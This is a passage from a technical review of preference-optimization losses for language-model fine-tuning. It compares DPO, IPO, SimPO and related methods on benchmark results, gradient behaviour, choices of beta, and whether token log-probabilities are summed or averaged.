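Jang and colleagues replace the divisor with an estimate from the data. They train a classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected answers, and its log-odds give each pair a target of its own. The target is positive whenever the classifier ranks the pair correctly, so an error in the fine-tuned model no longer carries over into the loss. Their comparison covers two sets of preference data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Mistral-7B models. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after tuning each method:

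| Loss | Divisor | Llama, first dataset | Llama, second dataset | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | None | 27.0% | 35.7% | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| IPO | Reference | 35.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 19.8% |
| DPO | Reference | 39.0% | 46.6% | 15.1% | 25.4% |
| IRPO | Estimated | 40.0% | 48.3% | 12.9% | 28.1% |
| SimPO | None | 43.5% | 50.7% | 21.8% | 32.8% |

SimPO and ORPO use no reference model. SimPO beats both losses that do in every column, but ORPO never beats DPO. SimPO also averages over tokens, so the closest comparison is between DPO and IRPO, which both sum over them. IRPO beats DPO in three of four settings, by less than three points each time. Without the length correction, its largest lead is 15.4 points, so much of that lead probably comes from longer answers.

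All these runs began from a fine-tuned model, so even those with reference-free losses still used a reference for initialization. The results also include only final scores from the best-tuned runs, which would not show a collapse in longer training.

### Does the reference model prevent collapse?

The reference model, as a divisor, affects the loss for each pair only through its log-ratio between the two answers. Two reference models with the same log-ratios on the training pairs therefore give the same loss, even if they disagree about every other answer. This means the divisor cannot directly stop probability from moving to answers outside the data. It does change where the optimum is, and so how far training has to move the model to reach it.

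This fits the T5 results, where the choice of loss mattered far more than the reference distribution. It also fits the results for Li and colleagues' per-token loss, where training collapsed even with a reference model added. A well-chosen reference can still delay instability by keeping small the distance the model has to move, but updating the reference every round removes that limit.

The starting point probably does more to keep text fluent in short runs, because a policy that has changed little still writes much like the model it started from. This effect fades as training continues. Only the KL penalty on sampled answers acts directly on text outside the dataset. The weak KL penalty in the T5 runs did not keep training with the logistic loss stable, and none of these studies tried a stronger one.

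## When does the squared loss fail, and what does it cost?

Some failures of the squared loss have little to do with its shape. It over-optimised in small Pythia models, allowed probability to shift to unseen sequences in the tree experiment, and has no overall finite target when developers refresh the reference model every round. The formula (beta z − 1)² causes other problems. It sets the same target for every pair, pulls back pairs that exceed the target, and applies a larger gradient as the error grows. IPO also trails DPO on several benchmarks, but most of those comparisons don't show whether the loss or its settings caused the gap.

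### One vote as a target

At beta = 0.1, the squared loss sets a target margin of 10 nats whether the chosen answer is far better or barely better, so the target is a crude measure of how much better that answer is. Azar and colleagues started from a target proportional to the difference between the two answers' average win rates. They then proved that a single vote can replace this difference, because the two versions of the loss have the same minimum on average. *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes both steps.

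Suppose 80% of raters prefer a to b, and the data contain no other answers to the prompt. A single label sets the target margin at +10 nats with probability 80% and −10 nats with probability 20%. The mean target, 6 nats, minimizes the expected squared loss for this pair, but the targets have a standard deviation of 8 nats. If raters are evenly split, the best margin is zero, so any single label is off by 10 nats.

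A network can average out this noise if it treats similar pairs alike, but not if it memorises individual pairs, so the harm should grow with repeated passes through the data. It was evidently tolerable in the T5 experiment, where the squared loss kept its gains for 7 to 10 epochs.

### Can IPO's gradients become arbitrarily large?

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen a pair's margin at beta = 0.1, relative to its push at zero margin. A negative value means that training narrows the margin.

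| Margin (nats) | Logistic push | Squared push |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 2.0 | 11 |
| −20 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.04 | −3 |

The squared loss can push on a pair without limit, whereas the logistic push never exceeds twice its initial value. Under the squared loss, a mislabelled pair at −100 nats therefore has as much influence as eleven pairs at zero. The squared loss also pulls a pair at 40 nats back as hard as it pushes a pair at −20 nats forward. If both pairs depend on the same parameters, restraining the first can slow the correction of the second.

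In an appendix, *Explicit Preference Optimization* argues that IPO can destabilise training. The loss contains the reference model's log-ratio between the two answers and a target of 1/(2 lambda), where lambda is half of beta. Both can be any size, so the loss can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant (its maximum rate of change).

The reference log-ratio causes no such problem at the start of ordinary training, when every pair has a margin of zero and therefore the same slope. Dividing by the reference model keeps the early gradients small. On the UltraFeedback pairs that Yang and colleagues examined, the log-ratios of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. If they average about zero, a squared loss without the reference model would start at about 23 instead of 1. The objection does apply when training starts from a model other than the reference model.

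A large target affects training less than the steep initial slope of the loss would suggest. The loss (z − 1/(2 lambda))² has an initial slope of −10 at lambda = 0.1 and −1,000 at lambda = 0.001. But it equals (2 lambda z − 1)² multiplied by a constant, and Adam cancels most of that constant. Gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient, also limits the effect.

Large errors can still arise later in training. The squared loss has constant curvature, so in a simple linear model with a small enough learning rate, gradient descent steadily reduces even a huge error. This isn't guaranteed in a real network. However, *Explicit Preference Optimization* reports no measurements of IPO's gradients, so the instability remains possible, but nobody has shown that it is common.

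The paper's main objection applies even more strongly to the logistic loss. Suppose the reference model produces response a twice as often as response b, and two thirds of raters prefer a. The model already matches the raters, but both losses are minimized at a positive margin. At beta = 0.1, the best margin under the squared loss is 3.3 nats, which raises the odds from 2:1 to 56:1. Under the logistic loss it is 6.9 nats, which raises them to about 2,000:1. The paper proves that a loss of this type cannot improve the model on prompts where the reference model is poor without also changing it on some prompts where it already matches the raters. This is a fault only if the model should reproduce the raters' spread of opinion. A developer may prefer it to give the more popular answer every time.

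### Six losses across a wide range of beta

In an early study, Tang and colleagues relabeled the TL;DR comparisons with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used the same model for the final scores. They trained smaller T5 models with six losses: logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, the bounded "Savage" loss from classification, and a truncated squared loss, which is flat beyond the target. To find the best setting for each loss, they tried values of beta from 0.01 to 100 and two learning rates. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint scored every 2,000.

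With every loss, including the squared ones, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The best scores were similar and occurred at similar divergences. The losses differed mainly in their best beta, which was about 1 for the two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. In theory, the best betas for the squared and logistic losses should differ by only a factor of two near zero margin. The tenfold gap may reflect widely spaced test values of beta, and in another plot in the paper, the best logistic value is nearer 1.

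Comparing the truncated loss with the full squared loss helps separate the effect of having a finite target from the effect of pulling back pairs that have passed it. Both losses reached their best scores at about the same beta and kept the policy about equally close to the starting model, so pulling pairs back seems to have brought little benefit and done little harm in these runs.

Tang and colleagues also trained on the original human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 compare 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with beta between 0.1 and 1, and they performed roughly equally at 0.1. The best range shifted by about a factor of ten on the same posts, so a beta tuned on one set of labels may not suit another.

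These results do not fit easily with the T5 collapse that Agarwal and colleagues reported. Tang and colleagues used the same data, the same number of steps and models of the same family, but lower learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴. Even so, the learning rates of their faster runs add up to 0.6 over 20,000 steps. The collapsing experiment, whose rate climbed from zero over the first 2,000 steps, reached the same total at about step 7,000, when its logistic summaries were already bad. Tang and colleagues do not report a collapse specific to the logistic loss. They describe degraded quality at beta = 0.01 and slightly larger swings in KL divergence than with the other losses. Their plots pool checkpoints from many runs, which could hide a sudden failure in one of them, and the relabelling may have removed noise that contributed to the T5 collapse. Still, the study suggests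 that part of IPO's advantage at a shared beta comes from its tighter effective setting.

The squared loss also fails to constrain the policy adequately when beta is small. At large beta, the squared margins on the dataset and the KL divergence rose together. At small beta, the squared margins grew quickly and became a poor predictor of the divergence.

### Benchmark results and their settings

More recent comparisons mostly score finished models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, and from *Explicit Preference Optimization*:

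| Starting model | Source | DPO, length-corrected | IPO, length-corrected | DPO, raw | IPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | Deng and colleagues | 18.2% | 14.4% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | Deng and colleagues | 40.3% | 35.6% | 37.9% | 35.6% |
| Mistral-7B, base | Deng and colleagues | 15.1% | 11.8% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | Deng and colleagues | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
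| Llama-3-8B, base | *Explicit Preference Optimization* | 16.7% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 11.2% |

IPO trails DPO in every row, by 3 to 7 points after the length correction. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, Deng and colleagues found that the two losses were within 0.1 points of each other on three models and that DPO was 0.4 points ahead on the fourth.

The five rows are probably not independent evidence, because much of the table may depend on one hyperparameter search. Deng and colleagues describe their baselines as thoroughly tuned, but the DPO and IPO figures appear to come from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* trained its own models but took the settings for both losses from that paper.

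Other comparisons are more mixed. IPO beat DPO in one of Jang and colleagues' four settings and matched it on Yan and colleagues' mathematics problems.

The largest gap comes from *Margin Adaptive DPO*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TL;DR summaries. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared each pair of summaries in both orders and awarded a win only if it chose the same one twice. The paper's own method had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 31 to 35 points against DPO and 65 to 68 points against IPO. The paper does not compare IPO with DPO directly, but these figures suggest that IPO did much worse.

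The paper concludes that a uniform target is too rigid for summarisation. That is hard to reconcile with the T5 experiment, in which the squared loss did well on the same collection. The settings may instead explain the result. The search covered the same three values of beta for each method (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and the paper lists a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The IPO target is 1/(2 beta) in the paper's notation, so these values give targets of 50, 10 and 5 nats. If the best target was 1 or 2 nats, the search could not have found it.

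*Explicit Preference Optimization* set lambda to 0.1 and used the same learning rate for both losses in its dialogue experiments. This gave IPO a target of 5 nats, while the logistic loss initially behaved as if its target were 20. These runs and those in *Margin Adaptive DPO* lasted one epoch. IPO's clearest advantage in the T5 experiment appeared only after the first epoch, so one-epoch comparisons can reveal its drawbacks but are unlikely to show that advantage.

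### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The theory behind both losses uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but some programs divide it by the number of tokens. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that developers commonly do this without saying so, and cites a 2024 change to Hugging Face's training library.

The libraries differ on this point. Hugging Face's trainer sums the log-probabilities for standard DPO but averages them when a developer selects IPO, with 1/(2 beta) as the target. The code released with the original DPO paper sums them for both losses. The same IPO setting can therefore mean very different things. For two answers of equal length, the targets for the whole answer are:

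| Beta, with target 1/(2 beta) | Summed (nats) | Averaged, 31-token summary (nats) | Averaged, 182-token answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 1,550 | 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 155 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 31 | 182 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 9.1 |

A developer who switches from DPO to IPO in Hugging Face's trainer and leaves beta at 0.1 sets a target of 5 nats per token. That is twice what the failed logistic T5 runs had reached by the end. A target near 10 nats for a whole 182-token answer would require a beta of about 9.

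This could account for much of IPO's poor showing in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, which does not state whether it summed or averaged over tokens. If it averaged, even the tightest setting in its search meant a target of about 155 nats on a typical summary. *Explicit Preference Optimization* is also unclear about its AlpacaEval 2 run, where a lambda of 0.5 means a target of 1 nat for a whole answer if it summed, or 1 nat per token if it averaged. The paper's dialogue runs used a modified version of the original DPO code, so they probably used sums.

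Averaging also changes what the loss optimises. Azar and colleagues derived the squared loss from a KL penalty on whole answers, and their derivation no longer holds exactly when each log-ratio is divided by its answer's length. But averaging stops long answers from producing large margins merely because they have more tokens.

### Replacing the constant with a measured difference

The most direct remedy for the uniform target is to measure how much better one answer is. If a reward model scores the two answers, the loss becomes

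(beta z − reward difference)²

with a target margin of reward difference / beta. At beta = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 sets a target of 1 nat and a difference of 3 sets a target of 30. IPO is the special case in which every difference is 1.

Fisch and colleagues call this reward-model distillation and use a frozen reference model. They report that it works better than DPO when the preference labels are biased. REBEL, a reinforcement learning method from 2024, applies the same formula in rounds. In each round it samples new answers, scores them, and uses the latest policy as the divisor. In its developers' experiments, REBEL performed as well as or better than DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Because REBEL changes the source of the answers as well as the loss, these results do not show how much the squared loss contributed.

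Like IPO, both methods have constant curvature, a finite target for each pair, and an unlimited gradient. They also add a weakness, because errors in the reward model carry over into the target. A mistaken reward difference of 8 would set a target of 80 nats at beta = 0.1, more than the final margin of the collapsed T5 model.

Win rates avoid this problem because they lie between 0 and 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses a squared loss whose target is proportional to the difference between two answers' win rates against a set of opposing answers. At beta = 0.1 in the notation used here, the target is 20 nats times this difference. Answers with win rates of 60% and 50% get a target of 2 nats, and no pair can have a target above 20 nats.

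Horwitz and colleagues also derive the gradient for a policy with one adjustable score per answer. It is proportional to the distance between the current scores and the best ones, so it is large when errors are large and shrinks as the policy approaches its target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes this growth as a danger, but in this setting it makes training converge quickly. Horwitz and colleagues then replace the average win rate with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and report that this matches or improves on the average version. Both versions use a squared loss, so the comparison does not show whether a logistic loss would have done worse.

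All these losses depend only on the margin, so they don't stop both answers from losing probability together. Cal-DPO, another method from 2024, addresses this by adding a separate squared term for each answer. Its stated aim is to match true rewards, but in practice it uses constant targets, with a fixed rise for the chosen answer and an equal fall for the rejected one. This removes much of the room for displacement within a pair. But when the chosen answers resemble samples from the reference model, their average log-probability has to fall as the policy moves away from that model. The policy can then meet Cal-DPO's target only by memorising the training answers.

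### Adaptive margins without a squared loss

Other methods vary the demand on each pair but keep the logistic loss. *Margin Adaptive DPO* first trains a reward model and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

weight = s(c × h) / s(h), with s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here h is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. With c = 4 and a reward difference of 1, a label that matches the reward model's ranking gets a weight of 1.34, and one that contradicts it gets 0.07. If the labels occur in Bradley-Terry proportions, the weighting raises the best value of beta z from 1 to 4. The method therefore gives little weight to labels on close pairs when they contradict the reward model's ranking.

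A small c lowers the target for clear pairs much less than the paper suggests. The paper's first proposition gives the best value of beta z as c × h for every pair, which implies that a small c greatly lowers the target. But the proof doesn't account for the weight being fixed at 1 when a label strongly contradicts the reward model. Because of this, the target for a reward difference of 10 can fall only to about 9.3, however small c is.

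The ablation results fit this reading. Plain DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45% over the untuned model. Weakening the signal on clear pairs raised this to between 48% and 52%, while strengthening it on close pairs raised it to between 80% and 83%. IPO's uniform target also exceeds the true reward difference on close pairs, which is another reason to doubt that this target alone explains why IPO performed so poorly in the same paper.

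This method keeps only part of IPO's stability. Most pairs have a single label, and on those pairs a logistic loss multiplied by a positive weight still has no finite minimum. The method does bound the gradient. The paper tested this by reversing 30% of the training labels, all on clear pairs, and turning off gradient clipping. The gradients stayed close to those of plain DPO, while a version without the fixed weight had enormous spikes. The test did not include IPO, so it doesn't show how much harm IPO's growing gradient does.

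Deng and colleagues' method, AMaPO, adapts the margin without a reward model. Like SimPO, it uses a logistic loss on average log-probabilities per token. It adds no margin for pairs that the policy ranks better than the batch average, but for pairs below the average it adds one that grows exponentially with the shortfall. The margin jumps abruptly at the average. With AMaPO's best beta of about 3, two pairs with scores very close to 1 can get pushes of 0.27 and 0.88, depending on which side of the average they fall. The formula also works as intended only when the average is positive. If the policy ranks most of a batch wrongly, the extra margin goes to the better-ranked pairs instead.

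AMaPO scored 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama base model, compared with 22.0% for SimPO. Removing the adaptive scaling lowered the base model's score by more than five points but raised the instruct model's from 46.1% to 47.2%. Like SimPO, AMaPO has no reference model and never quite stops pushing preferred and rejected responses apart, so its design does not rule out the damage seen in longer SimPO runs.

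*Explicit Preference Optimization* takes a third route with a squared loss on probabilities. Let p be the chosen answer's share of the probability that the policy gives to the two answers, and q the same share under the reference model. One version of its loss is

(p − (1 − lambda + lambda × q))²

The error can't exceed 1, and its slope with respect to the log-odds never exceeds about 0.3. But this slope contains the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero when the policy strongly favours either answer. With summed log-probabilities and lambda = 0.2, a pair misranked by 30 nats has a slope of about 10⁻¹³, so the loss barely corrects the worst errors. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens would reduce this problem. In the AlpacaEval 2 comparison, this version had a length-corrected win rate of 20.3%, ahead of DPO at 16.7% and IPO at 13.3%. Its raw win rate matched DPO's at 14.6%, so its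 lead over DPO depends entirely on the length correction.
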